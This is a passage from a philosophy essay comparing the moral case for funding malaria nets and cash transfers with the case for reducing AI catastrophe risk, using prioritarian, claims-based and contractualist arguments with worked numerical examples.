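Parfit answers the second argument by arguing that the shift can only concern what we ought to do, not how good the outcomes are. Suppose Jack can have a treatment that lets him live to 70, or one with equal chances of letting him live to 90 or to 60, and that his possible gain of twenty years just outweighs his possible loss of ten. If these judgements are about how good the outcomes are, then twenty extra years for Jill must also outweigh ten lost years for Jack, because her life matters as much as his, so there would be no shift.

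Parfit thinks prioritarians can accept the shift if they give weight to people's prospects as well as to outcomes. If Jack takes the gamble for his own sake, his life expectancy is 75 and Jill's is 70 either way. If Jill instead has the chance of gaining twenty years while Jack risks losing ten, his life expectancy is 65 and hers is 80. The total is 145 in both cases, but the lower of the two life expectancies is 70 in the first case and 65 in the second. A prioritarian can therefore say, on the basis of Jack's own absolute level, that the reason for taking the gamble is weaker in the second case.

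This answers the second argument well but does not defeat the first, because a view that gives some weight to outcomes will still favour treating the single patient's very severe impairment.

Parfit also reverses the argument, using his case in which either Tom or Ted is very badly off and the other is well off, but nobody knows which. Otsuka agrees that we should help whoever is badly off, even though both would have better prospects if we helped whoever is well off. Parfit objects that Tom's situation is the same as when he is alone and equally likely to be badly off or well off. If Tom has a justified complaint in one case, it is hard to see why he would not have one in the other.

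Otsuka (2012), in *Prioritarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, distinguishes cases by what the decision-maker knows. We can justifiably go by expected benefits if they are all we have to go on, but we should overcome the ignorance behind the calculation if we can. He credits this reasoning to Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, who argue that we should decide as we would with full information. We know that one of Tom and Ted is badly off and that we would help that person if we could identify him. When Tom is alone, we cannot say what we would do with full information, because that depends on how things turn out for him.

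Some children will almost certainly die without bednets, while a universal AI catastrophe may never happen. The full-information argument therefore supports giving extra weight to the children whom malaria would kill, but doesn't support doing the same for people who might die in a shared catastrophe.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve returned to the dispute in a later handbook chapter, "Equality versus Priority". They see merits in both egalitarian and prioritarian views, but still conclude that egalitarian views do more to respect the unity of the individual and the separateness of persons.

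### What makes a claim stronger

As Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey state the Competing Claims View, which Otsuka also defends, a person has a claim only if his interests are at stake. His claim to an option is stronger the more that option promotes his interests, and the worse off he is relative to others whose interests conflict with his. On this view, inequality is not bad in itself. Someone who is badly off has no claim if nothing could make him any better off, however far he is behind other people.

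In the case of Albert and Bob, the strength of each boy's claim depends on how large the possible harm or benefit is, how likely it is, and how well off he is compared with the other boy. A claim to escape a 1 in 1,000 risk of death is therefore weaker than an otherwise similar claim to escape certain death.

Relative condition includes both prospects and outcomes. Albert has the stronger claim because his prospects would be worse than Bob's and he would be worse off than Bob no matter what happened. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey do not say what to do when the two comparisons give different results, as they can for the three imagined people. The poor adult is worse off than the rich adult both in prospect and if they die now. The poor child and the poor adult have equal prospects as long as their risks are small, but the child would have had far less than the adult if both died now. Whether being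 worse off gives the child the stronger claim depends on how much weight outcomes get.

The authors give no formula for the strength of a claim. They say what makes a claim stronger when everything else stays the same, which ranks only some claims. If two people would gain equally and with the same probability, the worse-off person has the stronger claim. The view doesn't specify how much more the better-off person would have to gain for the two claims to be equally strong. It also doesn't specify how quickly a claim weakens as the benefit becomes less probable, although multiplying the benefit by its probability is a natural assumption. The view has no equivalent of γ, so calculating a number from it requires further assumptions.

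The condition that interests must conflict matters when a danger is shared. If lowering AI risk cost nothing, everyone would benefit, no claims would compete, and poverty would not give poor people a stronger claim to it. Claims compete because the money could be spent on something else. If the poor child would gain more from a net than from the reduction in AI risk, her interests conflict with those of the rich adult, who gains nothing from the net. She then has a claim in favour of aid, even though reducing AI risk would also benefit her.

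Parfit doubts that the strength of a person's claim depends on a comparison with others. He calls people who think it does "Claim Egalitarians". "Claim Prioritarians" hold instead that it depends on the person's own level of well-being, regardless of whether anyone else is better off. A Claim Prioritarian can still say that the worse off of two people has the stronger claim, because that person is at a lower absolute level. Claim Egalitarians also have to say which comparison matters, and Parfit lists the average level, the median and the level of the best off. Restricting the comparison to people whose interests conflict rules out bystanders, but it doesn't settle which level to use when there are many rivals at different levels.

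Andrew Williams has suggested an intermediate position, *restricted prioritarianism*. It gives priority to the worse off only when different people's interests conflict, but it measures how badly off each person is in absolute terms. A restricted prioritarian can be indifferent about the single patient and still favour the very severely impaired members of the group. This position needs a reason why priority should apply only between people. Porter observes that prioritarians whose motivation does not apply to one-person cases would have no reason to disregard what is best in prospect for the single patient. Restricted prioritarians can accept this, since they do not want to disregard it.

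In most choices, restricted prioritarianism and the Competing Claims View will favour the same person. They differ if everyone's level rises together. If the poor adult and the rich adult each gained 100 units of lifetime well-being, then with γ at 1, small gains to him would count 1.3 times as much as small gains to her, down from 2.2 times. The gap between them would still be 39.5 units, so someone who judges relative position by the gap might think the poor adult's claim had lost none of its advantage. The difference has little practical importance for people living on less than three dollars a day, who are badly off in both absolute and relative terms.

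### Discounting claims and adding them up

Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey leave open whether to add up the claims of many people. Under Voorhoeve's 2014 rule for limited aggregation, we set aside any claim that is too weak compared with the strongest claim competing with it, add up the rest weighted by their strength, and choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum.

Voorhoeve connects relevance to what people may do on their own behalf. A person may keep the use of his legs rather than give it up to save a stranger's life, but he may not let the stranger die to spare himself a headache. As Voorhoeve states the rule, a claim is stronger the lower the level from which the claimant would benefit. He doesn't mention how rival claimants fare, so the rule is compatible with both Parfit's Claim Prioritarianism and a comparative view.

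The view's results for small risks depend on whether we discount claims for probability before or after testing whether they are strong enough to count. Suppose someone faces a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. If we discount first, their claim loses 99.9% of its strength and may be too weak to count against the claim of someone who will certainly die without help. If we discount afterwards, it easily passes the test.

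Otsuka also discusses the discounting of risks in another paper, "Risking Life and Limb", where he elaborates on the difference between epistemic and objective risks. He defines a person's *epistemic chances* as the chances they have according to our justified beliefs, given the evidence, about what the objective chances are. These beliefs can still be false. Suppose ten of 10,000 children already have a fatal infection, but nobody knows which ten. On the evidence, each child has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. In fact, ten will die without treatment and the others are in no danger. Since Otsuka thinks we should look past our ignorance when we can, he has reason not to discount those ten children's claims to a thousandth of their strength.

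A shared AI risk may also be largely epistemic, because estimates of it partly reflect our ignorance of how the technology works. It still differs from the infection case, where we know that ten of the children will die, because we do not know that anyone will die from AI. Even someone who distrusts epistemic chances has no better basis for judging the AI risk, so the case for discounting remains.

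### People who may never exist

The Competing Claims View has a stranger implication when a choice affects who will exist. Otsuka considers a choice between a larger benefit to someone with a mild impairment and a smaller one to someone with a severe impairment. Suppose that choosing to treat the severe impairment would bring a different person into existence. The severely impaired person whom we leave untreated could then never have been better off, so she has no complaint, and it is easier to justify helping the mildly impaired person. A critic can object that her condition is as bad as if we could have treated her. Otsuka holds that merely possible people have no claim to come into existence, though people with some chance of existing can have claims in proportion to that chance. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey accept that claims play no part in some such cases, and that we need other principles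 to decide them.

A related case of Otsuka's causes trouble for egalitarians more generally. Only one of two possible people will ever exist, and it is widely agreed which outcome is better. Prioritarians can easily explain this judgement by the absolute level of well-being of whoever exists. Egalitarians seem unable to, because the two people never both exist to be compared, as Harvard's summary (2026) explains. O'Brien (2026), in *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could*, argues that egalitarians can explain it. As his full title indicates, he thinks it can matter that a person is worse off than someone who could have existed instead. The dispute affects how far comparative views extend, but not a choice between aid and AI risk reduction for people alive today, all of whom already have interests at stake.

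### The poor adult's choice for himself

Suppose the poor adult can have either the cash transfer or a lower risk of dying in an AI catastrophe, and his choice affects nobody else. The transfer is worth 0.5 to him, and he would lose 17.5 by dying now, so lowering his risk by 2.86 percentage points (0.5 ÷ 17.5) has the same expected benefit as the transfer. The table shows the break-even figures under each standard. Like all results from this example, they illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates of what real transfers or research achieve.

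| Standard | Fall in AI risk that equals the transfer |
|---|---|
| Expected well-being | 2.86 percentage points |
| Ex ante priority | 2.86 percentage points |
| Ex post priority, square root | 2.39 percentage points |
| Ex post priority, logarithm | 1.97 percentage points |

Ex ante priority gives the same figure as expected well-being because, with only one person to consider, the option with the higher expected total also has the higher value of *g*. Ex post priority gives the transfer less weight because the extra 0.5 comes at the end of a full life, when he already has 32.5. With the logarithm, raising his total from 32.5 to 33 is worth about 0.0153, while living to 65 instead of dying at 30 is worth 0.773. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.97 percentage points.

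These figures assume the transfer is certain to benefit him. If the catastrophe could come before he spends the money, they all fall in the same proportion. For any of them, the initial risk would have to be at least that large, and the reduction would have to be far larger than the 1 in 10,000 that Rethink Priorities mention for efforts against extinction.

The standards disagree about any fall in risk between the lowest and highest break-even figures. A fall of 2.5 percentage points, for example, would be worth about 0.44 to the poor adult in expectation, less than the 0.5 he would get from the transfer. Ex post priority would still favour the risk reduction, with either the square root or the logarithm. On the Competing Claims View, he is the only claimant, and his claim is to the option that is better for him in prospect, which is the transfer. Giving it to him would not make anyone else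 better off than him, so there is no rival whose position could strengthen a claim to protection from early death. The break-even figure on this view is therefore still 2.86 percentage points, rather than 1.97.

Parfit would not require the poor adult to choose the risk reduction either, partly out of respect for his autonomy. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey make Albert a child to keep autonomy out of the case. A fairer test of the disagreement is a case where a donor must choose for the poor adult and cannot ask him. Parfit would then want the donor to be cautious, and could accept a figure below 2.86.

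If the poor adult's own caution about dying young is part of what is good for him, he would lose more than 17.5 by dying at thirty. A loss of 25.3 would lower the break-even figure to 1.97 on expected well-being alone. The Competing Claims View could then accept the lower figure, because that figure would measure how much he has to lose, with no extra weight for being badly off.

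## The claims-based case for helping the poor first

The poor adult choosing for himself only compares his own possible gains, but a donor must choose between people and may have to justify the choice to those who go without help. *Contractualism* makes justification to others the test of right and wrong. In Scanlon's version, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong because we cannot justify it to others, and we cannot justify it if someone could reasonably reject any principle that would permit it.

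Scanlon holds that people may object to a principle only on their own behalf, so five people cannot pool their objections into a stronger one. A person also cannot reject a principle merely because it burdens her, since every alternative might burden someone else far more. In the transmitter room, Jones can reject the principle of helping the most people because it would leave him in agony. No viewer can reject a principle of preventing serious harm to a few people, even if it slightly inconveniences many.

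### From certain harms to small risks

The Rethink Priorities essay, by Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author, applies this theory to charity, starting with harms that will certainly happen unless we prevent them. If we should free Jones even though this interrupts the match for millions, we should also prevent a grave harm to one person rather than tiny harms to any number of others. A donor's choice to do this is, if anything, easier to justify, because cutting the broadcast harms the viewers, while the donor only leaves small harms unprevented.

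The number of people can still matter when the harms are closer in size. Suppose a rescuer can save either Nora from death or a group of other people from paraplegia. Scanlon argued that a rescuer who can save either one person or two others from death, and simply saves the one, acts as though the additional person were not there. Rethink Priorities extend this reasoning to Nora's case, arguing that each additional person facing paraplegia should move the rescuer a little closer to saving the group, until at some number the rescuer has to save them. The extension is weaker than Scanlon's original argument because someone who saves Nora may have considered the additional person and judged that person's claim to be smaller than hers.

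The argument then treats a small probability of a grave harm like a small harm, which is why Rethink Priorities would help Amy before the 200 people at much lower risk. But they don't think every difference in probability matters this much. They accept that a rescuer should remove a 0.49 risk from each of 1,000 people before removing a 0.5 risk from one.

The remaining claim is the empirical one that giving to the Against Malaria Foundation lowers some people's risk of death by much more than work against extinction lowers anyone's. Giving to such a charity is more like giving nets to people picked at random across a region than to 1,000 children who would otherwise certainly die, so each recipient's risk falls only slightly. Rethink Priorities thinks that work against extinction usually lowers each person's risk of dying in a catastrophe by much less still, but accepts that the answer would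 change if AI risk were high enough and could be reduced enough.

In the three-person example, the poor child's claim is only about eight times as strong as the rich adult's. If AI risk fell by 1 in 10,000, the child would gain a tenth as much as from a net, so she is better off by about 0.028 if the donor buys the net. The adult is better off by 0.0036 if the donor funds the research. A factor of eight falls between the two cases in which Rethink Priorities give a verdict. In one, Amy's risk is fifty times that of each of the others, and in the other, 0.5 is compared with 0.49. Someone who compares claims one at a time will buy the net. But billions of people have a claim to the research, so someone who adds up claims of similar strength must decide whether claims that differ by a factor of eight are similar enough.

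### Frick's case for judging by prospects

Rethink Priorities take their treatment of risk from Frick's (2015) *Contractualism and social risk*. *Ex ante contractualism* holds that we should satisfy the strongest individual claim. The strength of a person's claim depends on how much an option improves her expected well-being before anyone knows the outcome. Rüger's (2018) *On Ex Ante Contractualism* explains the view through Frick's vaccination example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless we give them one of three vaccines.

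| Effect of the vaccine | Strongest complaint ex ante | Strongest complaint ex post |
|---|---|---|
| Saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs | A paralysed leg | A paralysed leg |
| Gives each child a separate 0.1% chance of dying and otherwise a full recovery | A 0.1% risk of death | Death |
| Fully protects 999,000 children and fails for 1,000 whose names we know | Certain death | Death |

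Frick prefers the vaccine that gives every child a 0.1% risk of death, even though it will probably let about 1,000 children die. An ex post contractualist would instead choose the vaccine that leaves children with paralysed legs, because someone will almost certainly die under either of the other two vaccines. Frick objects that this overlooks the difference between knowing that someone will die and knowing which children will die.

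Frick's main argument considers one child at a time. Suppose Ann is the only patient, and that on a scale from 0 for death to 10 for full health, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8. The risky vaccine gives her an expected 9.99, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose it. The same reasoning applies to each of the other children, and afterwards we can tell every family that we chose the option with the best prospects for their child. Frick relies on the principle that Adler and Rabinowicz reject, that an option with better prospects for everyone is better overall. Scanlon originally defended the ex post version of contractualism, as Suikkanen notes in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, but according to Rüger he later changed his mind and credited Frick's work.

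Rüger thinks contractualists should resist. In one of his cases, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes us choose where he shoots. He can fire at Zeta, whose box is ordinary glass, and kill her, or he can fire at the other 25, who will survive behind thicker glass but be disfigured, leaving them at 9.5 on the same scale. Contractualists would save Zeta. But suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is behind the ordinary glass. Each hostage then has an expected 9.62 if the villain fires at that box and 9.52 if he fires at the others, so ex ante contractualism supports letting the person behind the ordinary glass die. Rüger sees no reason why making the boxes opaque should matter.

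The same objection is a problem for aid. Nobody knows in advance which children a large delivery of nets will save. On the ex ante view, each of them therefore has only a small claim, because each faces only a small risk.

### Ten patients and a hundred million people

Curran tries to reach a similar conclusion without choosing between the ex ante and ex post views. Curran mainly argues against longtermism, which gives great weight to improving the far future, but the central case involves people already alive. In it, Arthur, a philanthropist, can either treat the ten dying patients or halve the one-in-a-million AI risk for 100 million people.

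Ex ante, the treatment takes each patient from certain death to almost certain survival, while the alternative raises each other person's chance of survival by five in ten million. A patient's claim is therefore about two million times as strong, and anyone who compares claims one at a time must fund the treatment. Under limited aggregation, the answer depends on whether the weaker claims are relevant. Curran turns Voorhoeve's point about what people may do on their own behalf into a test of relevance. A claim is relevant only if the claimant could permissibly let the other person suffer the greater harm to avoid suffering the lesser harm herself.

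Curran applies the test to Harry, who sees a child choking on the other side of a road with poor visibility. If he crosses, there is a very small chance that a car will kill him. Most people would think it wrong for him not to cross, so a tiny risk of death seems irrelevant when someone else faces a large one. Curran adds that nobody will experience the sum of 100 million small changes in prospects, so adding them together treats them as though they all fell on one person.

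Harry's case is convincing for the ten patients, but less so for bednets. Suppose he could spare a stranger a 1 in 1,000 risk of death by taking on a 1 in 10,000 risk himself. Accepting would be generous, but he could probably refuse without doing anything wrong. If so, people's claims to a 1 in 10,000 reduction in AI risk would be relevant to a child's claim to a net. At the much smaller reduction in Curran's case, each claim would be 2,000 times weaker than the child's, and Harry would have much less excuse for refusing.

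On an ex post view, it matters whether people's risks are independent. If each of the 100 million faced a separate danger, the research would save about fifty people, and Arthur could tell the patients that fifty others would have died in their place. But an AI catastrophe kills everyone or nobody. Curran therefore counts 100 million claims against death and discounts each by 99.99995%, because the research is so unlikely to prevent a catastrophe. Arthur can be almost certain that nobody else will die because he treats the ten. Curran concludes that Arthur has to treat them whether he compares claims one at a time or allows limited aggregation.

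This argument supports providing nets better than the ex ante argument does. About ten of the 10,000 children in the earlier example will die without nets, and ex post their claims are nearly as strong as those of Curran's patients. A drawback is that the argument can give very different weight to two dangers that threaten each person equally and kill the same number of people on average, because in one of them everyone dies together. Curran accepts this, holding that averages matter only as far as they track what we can reasonably expect to happen, and so what we can say to the people we don't help.

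One objection is that many catastrophic risks are much higher than one in a million. Curran replies that the claims are weak because the donation changes the risk so little, not because the risk is low. Lowering a risk from 20% to 19.99995% would give each person the same claim as lowering a much smaller risk by the same amount. Curran argues that we should expect such small changes because we cannot predictably control the very far future. This argument has less force for people alive today, since a catastrophe would have to happen within their lifetimes to threaten them.

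A harder objection is that we should test claims for relevance before discounting them. Every claim in the case would then count, because each is a claim against death, and the total would be fifty lives against ten. Curran answers with the example of a flight path over a remote island, which would save many travellers time but create a tiny risk that a plane falls on the island's only inhabitant. If we tested for relevance first, the travellers' convenience could never count against a death, and we would have to ban the route however small the risk.

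That is a good reason not to test relevance only before discounting, but it leaves open a rule that counts a claim if it is relevant either before or after. Such a rule would permit the flights, because the inhabitant's discounted claim is no longer far stronger than a traveller's, and it would still count the claims of people at risk from AI. But it would need some justification beyond giving the desired answers.

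Curran does not treat the result as decisive against work on catastrophic risk. The same reasoning would count against much of what governments do about natural disasters, and some readers will take that as evidence against limiting aggregation. Curran finds it plausible both that we must not let a train kill a man to spare its passengers a delay and that we may work to prevent catastrophes, but suspects that no moral theory can consistently include both claims.

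### Whether poverty itself counts

Neither argument depends on the beneficiaries being poor. Every step of Curran's argument would be the same if the ten patients were millionaires. Rethink Priorities treat a death from malaria and a death in a global catastrophe as about equally serious for the person who dies, and they do not mention income in the comparison. *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John 2014) describes a conflict in public health between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. Ex ante contractualism tends to favor saving those most at risk, who may be rich.

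Suppose the rich adult will die today unless she has an operation that is certain to work. She would gain 36, about 1,100 times the expected benefit of the poor child's net. On ex ante contractualism without priority to the worse off, her claim easily outweighs the child's. The Rethink Priorities argument favors poor people because donors can cheaply make a real difference to their chances of survival, and their low standard of living adds nothing to the strength of their claims.

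For poverty itself to count, contractualists have to let a low level of well-being strengthen a claim. In a footnote, Rethink Priorities mention versions of contractualism in which a person's claim is stronger if her expected well-being without help is low, and they report that many ex ante contractualists accept such a version. But with the logarithm used earlier, this addition still leaves the rich patient's claim about 700 times as strong as the child's, because the two look almost equally badly off. The rich patient is about to die with a lifetime total of 36, while the child will probably grow up, so her expected total without the net is about 32.5.

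An ex post version gives more weight to the possibility that the child dies at two. Even so, the rich patient's claim is about 200 times as strong with a logarithmic function, and the child's claim is stronger only if γ is above roughly 2.8. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a small risk to a poor child outweighs certain death for someone rich only on a view that gives very strong priority to the worse off.

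Priority to the worse off strengthens claims on both sides of the choice between aid and AI safety. Without it, the poor child's claim to a net and the rich adult's claim to lower AI risk are equally strong when the research would reduce the risk by about 4.7 in 10,000. Giving the poor child's claim extra weight raises that figure, but only to 5 in 10,000. If the research would reduce the risk by more than that, another poor child of the same age who won't receive a net has more to gain from it than the first child would lose by not getting hers. The two children are equally badly off, so priority to the worse off doesn't favor either. Poverty would affect the comparison more if a donor could provide nets to every poor child.

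Curran notes a further complication if future people face a high enough risk. They can then expect to be badly off, so a view that gives priority to the worse off might give more weight to even a small improvement in their prospects. Likewise, a high risk from AI would lower the expected well-being of everyone alive today, including the rich, and so strengthen their claims to protection.

Another way to give weight to poverty is to treat it as an injustice. Rethink Priorities accept that injustice can create claims of its own but deny that these always take priority. In their example, Bill has maliciously broken Ann's window and can either repair it or save Carl, a stranger, from a slow and agonising death. He should save Carl, even though he has wronged Ann. So if a poor person is a victim of injustice, her claim may be stronger, but a sufficiently serious threat to someone else could still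 outweigh it.

### The billion-dollar cure and the small community

Readers of the Rethink Priorities essay have objected that contractualism would not lead a donor to fund bednets. Suppose Mary has a rare disease that will certainly kill her, and a cure costs a billion dollars. Split among the US population, that is about three dollars each, and nobody's claim to keep three dollars comes close to Mary's claim to live. But three dollars is also roughly the price of a net. If each net had a 1 in 1,000 chance of averting a death, the same billion would save more than 300,000 children. Each child's claim is still only a thousandth as strong as Mary's, so pairwise comparison favors funding the cure.

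Fischer has endorsed the reply that deaths are relevant to other deaths however improbable they are, so the children's claims may add up and defeat Mary's. This supports the case for the nets but undermines the argument against AI safety work, because a small risk of dying in an AI catastrophe is then relevant to a child's risk of dying from malaria. The reply also uses the order of calculation that Curran rejects. Anyone who accepts it needs a different reason why billions of small claims don't outweigh the children's.

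Fischer also suggests applying contractualism only to the options a donor is seriously considering, not to all possible acts. If nobody is proposing to spend a billion dollars on Mary, the donor can compare nets with AI safety work and leave her out. This is reasonable practical advice, but it makes the case for nets depend on which alternatives happen to be available.

A related problem arises without Mary. Because each recipient's risk falls so little, a donor might satisfy stronger individual claims by helping needy people in a small, known community. Even if the benefits were a hundred times smaller, a much higher chance of receiving them could more than offset the difference. This happens in the three-person example, where the cash transfer gives the poor adult about sixteen times the expected benefit that the net gives the child, so the transfer comes first when claims are compared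 one person at a time. Rethink Priorities mention cash transfers as the simpler case for their argument and say they chose nets because the argument is stronger if it works even for nets.

Fischer accepts that contractualism may favour something other than current global health charities, and says it would be surprising if people had already found the ideal set of charities for an aim they didn't have in mind. He adds that a modest chance of averting death can outweigh many lesser benefits, and that people have weaker claims to large amounts of a donor's money than to small ones. This last point weakens the claim to Mary's billion-dollar cure, but does little to weaken the claims of a small community that a donor could help cheaply. In that case, the comparison depends on figures that nobody in the exchange provides.

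Critics also find it absurd to save one identified person rather than a million others merely because we can't tell in advance who the million will be. Fischer agrees that this is a bad result but doesn't consider it reason enough to reject the theory, because he thinks every moral theory has some implications that are hard to accept. He prefers to use several theories and look for actions that most of them support.

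This is why the essay's title is a conditional. Fischer aims to show what follows if contractualism is true, so that anyone who thinks it might be has a reason not to put all their resources into reducing extinction risk. Even that more modest conclusion needs a rule for acting under moral uncertainty. A donor who thinks contractualism has a one-in-ten chance of being right might give a tenth of her budget to aid, or follow the theory she finds most likely and give nothing to aid. Scanlon also meant his theory to cover only what we owe to each other, so a donor could accept it and still think that something else matters more. Fischer replies that what we owe to others may take precedence over other moral considerations.

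The essay's claim is conditional on contractualism, so objections to contractualism itself do not undermine it. Mary's case still could, because it is an argument that the case for nets does not follow even if contractualism is true.

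## The case that a shared risk can outweigh aid

An AI catastrophe would kill the extremely poor along with everyone else, so a donor who funds AI safety research is not simply choosing the rich over the poor. The research also helps poor people whom no charity can reach. For example, it may be impossible to deliver bed nets to children in a war zone, but a lower risk of catastrophe protects them too.

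### Two equally poor children

Suppose a donor can buy nets or fund AI safety research. One poor child will get a net if the donor buys them, and a second poor child of the same age will not. If the donor funds the research, both children face a slightly lower risk of dying in a catastrophe. Let *q* be the fall in risk from a net and *d* the fall in AI risk. Each child would lose the same amount, *L*, by dying now. Because they are equally badly off, each unit of that loss also has the same average priority weight, *W*. The benefits are:

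Net, for the first child: *q* × *W* × *L*

Research, for the second child: *d* × *W* × *L*

The ratio between the two children's claims is *q*/*d*, whatever the size of the weight *W*. The children are at the same level of well-being, so *W* raises both claims by the same factor. This is true even for someone who gives the worst off absolute priority, since neither child is worse off than the other.

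The first child would also benefit from the research, so her stake in the choice is only (*q* − *d*) × *W* × *L*. Her claim is weaker than the second child's if *d* is more than half of *q*. This is why the threshold for a net that lowers risk by 1 in 1,000 was 5 in 10,000, whatever the value of γ. If the research lowers AI risk by only 1 in 10,000, the first child's claim is nine times as strong as the second's, but only because the net changes her risk by more than the research would.

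The weights cancel exactly on the ex post version of the Priority View, because each child would die at two with a lifetime total of 1. On the ex ante version they cancel almost exactly. If the first child has a 1 in 100 chance of dying from malaria and the second has none, the first has a slightly lower expected total. With a logarithmic priority function, each unit of her loss then counts about 1% more. The Competing Claims View gives much the same result, since the children are equally badly off compared with everyone else.

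The cancelling is less complete when aid improves a life instead of saving it. If one poor adult could get the cash transfer and another, equally poor, could get only the lower AI risk, the extra weight would favour the research ex post, as it did when a single poor adult was choosing for himself.

### When the weights do not cancel

The argument compares two individuals, so it doesn't apply to someone who adds up benefits across people. Nets and cash transfers go to poor people, but most of those who gain from a lower AI risk are better off. The poor's share of that gain can be estimated for a world where 5% of people are like the poor child, 5% are like the poor adult and the rest are like the rich adult. Without priority weights, the extremely poor would receive about 7% of the benefit. On the ex post version with a logarithm, they would receive about 25% of the weighted benefit. Giving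 priority to the worse off strengthens the case for the research as a way of helping the poor, but it strengthens the case for nets more, because all of their benefit goes to poor children.

Without priority weights, preventing the poor child's death in this imagined world counts for about 0.9 times as much as preventing an average death from AI. With the logarithm, it counts for about 4.2 times as much ex post, or 1.8 times ex ante. These figures are only illustrative and probably exaggerate the difference, since many people above the extreme poverty line are much poorer than the rich adult. But they show that someone who adds up benefits cannot dismiss priority just because the risk is universal.

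The weights also fail to cancel if aid can reach someone worse off than the people the comparison assumes. A poorer recipient is not enough, because there will usually be someone just as poor whom the aid doesn't reach and who would benefit from lower AI risk. A child who will certainly die this week without treatment is a stronger example. Ex ante, her expected lifetime total without help is 1, while a healthy poor child's is close to 32.5. Lower AI risk is worth almost nothing to other children in her condition, since they will die before any catastrophe is likely. The strongest claim to lower AI risk therefore comes from someone better off than she is. If priority is modelled with a logarithm, it multiplies the dying child's advantage by about 3.6.

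A child who might get a bed net, by contrast, will probably survive without one, so the cancelling argument seems right for ordinary malaria prevention on an ex ante, pairwise view. It is much weaker for urgent treatment, and weaker still for anyone who adds up weighted benefits.

### How far numbers can outweigh priority

Someone who adds up benefits can still argue that AI risk research helps so many people that no reasonable priority weight would favour aid. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today. They say that risk aversion strengthens the case for preventing catastrophes, because a risk-averse person cares more about avoiding the worst outcomes. They discuss priority to the worse off only briefly, saying that similar remarks apply, with minor changes, to ex post prioritarianism.

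This is plausible for a future in which catastrophe leaves many people very badly off. It helps less when choosing between preventing malaria deaths and preventing deaths from AI among people alive today, because the ex post version gives extra weight to early deaths from either cause.

In the 2019 version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill replied more fully to the objection that future people will probably be richer than we are, so priority to the worse off favours people in extreme poverty now. First, they argued that future people might be even worse off than today's extremely poor, because of climate change, misaligned AI or a repressive world government. Much of the work they recommend aims to prevent such futures. Second, they argued that work on the far future does so much more good in total that only "quite an extreme priority weighting" would rank helping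 the extremely poor above it.

In their example, they supposed that a billion dollars of research could lower the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 0.001%, and that a quadrillion people may live in the future. Donating 10,000 dollars to that research would then be equivalent to saving 100,000 lives. The same sum spent on bed nets, at 3,500 dollars a life, would save about three, so the research would save about 35,000 times as many.

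Priority weights would have to be very large to overcome that. On the ex post version, the poor child's death counts for about 5 times as much as the rich adult's when γ is 1, about 70 times when γ is 2 and about 1,700 times when γ is 3. The weights have no fixed upper limit and grow especially fast for deaths in early childhood. But even 1,700 is far below 35,000, and many prioritarians would hesitate to use a weight that high.

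The margin disappears if only people alive today count. Lowering a risk to eight billion people by 0.001% prevents 80,000 deaths in expectation. If that costs a billion dollars, or 12,500 dollars per death, a donation of 10,000 dollars would prevent about 0.8 deaths. Nets would then save about three and a half times as many lives, before any priority weight is applied. If the research were ten times as effective as Greaves and MacAskill supposed, it would save almost three times as many lives as the nets, but a weight of about four on each child's death would be enough to favor the nets again. Their argument that numbers overwhelm priority depends heavily on counting future people, because a moderate priority weight can change the result when only people alive today count.

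Even the larger totals are open to dispute. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) argues that many calculations overstate what humanity gains by avoiding one catastrophe, because another may follow. One of the published estimates that Thorstad recalculates put the cost of saving a year of life by preventing biological catastrophes at between $31 and $1,600. When he adds a 20% risk of extinction from all sources each century, the cost rises to between $12,500 and $625,000. His benchmark for global health work is about $100.

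This correction matters much less for people alive today, who will not live through many centuries of other dangers. A 20% risk per century would remove only about 4% of the forty years that the rich adult stands to gain by avoiding a catastrophe now. An argument about present people leaves out the enormous numbers of future people, but it also avoids much of the uncertainty about them.

Large numbers don't persuade someone who refuses to add up small claims. Karri Heikkinen objects, in a working paper for the Global Priorities Institute, that strong longtermism is less robust than Greaves and MacAskill claim because it conflicts deeply with views that limit aggregation. In the 2019 version of their paper, Greaves and MacAskill argued that such views are best understood as claims about what we ought to do, not about which outcome is better. This only partly helps a donor who wants to know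 what she ought to do, because the views still apply to that question.

### The cost-benefit case for people alive today

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter in the collection *Essays on longtermism* (2025), Shulman and Thornley argue that the American government should spend far more on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters even if future generations do not matter at all. They use *cost-benefit analysis*, which puts a monetary value on a policy's effects and compares it with the cost.

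Shulman and Thornley start with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics, and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. Combined, these come to about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if the danger is constant. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, which is at least five-ninths of the world's population over the next decade. On these figures, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

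Ord's 10% estimate of AI risk includes catastrophes that permanently destroy humanity's potential without killing everyone. Shulman and Thornley count the full 10% as a risk of mass death, so they may overstate how likely AI is to kill people. But they note that their total leaves out engineered pandemics that would kill billions without being existential catastrophes, so it may be too low in that respect.

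They estimate that a package of measures against all three dangers would cost less than 400 billion dollars over ten years and lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. American agencies put a dollar value on saving lives using the *value of a statistical life*, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, or the extra wages they demand for small increases. The Department of Transportation's lowest figure is about 7 million dollars, which makes the benefit worth 1.27 trillion dollars.

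Because the benefit comes later than the cost, Shulman and Thornley discount it by 7% a year over the decade, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today, so the package is worth its cost even if nobody else counts. These assumptions are cautious, and they think a reduction of 0.5 points is a better estimate. With that figure, the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

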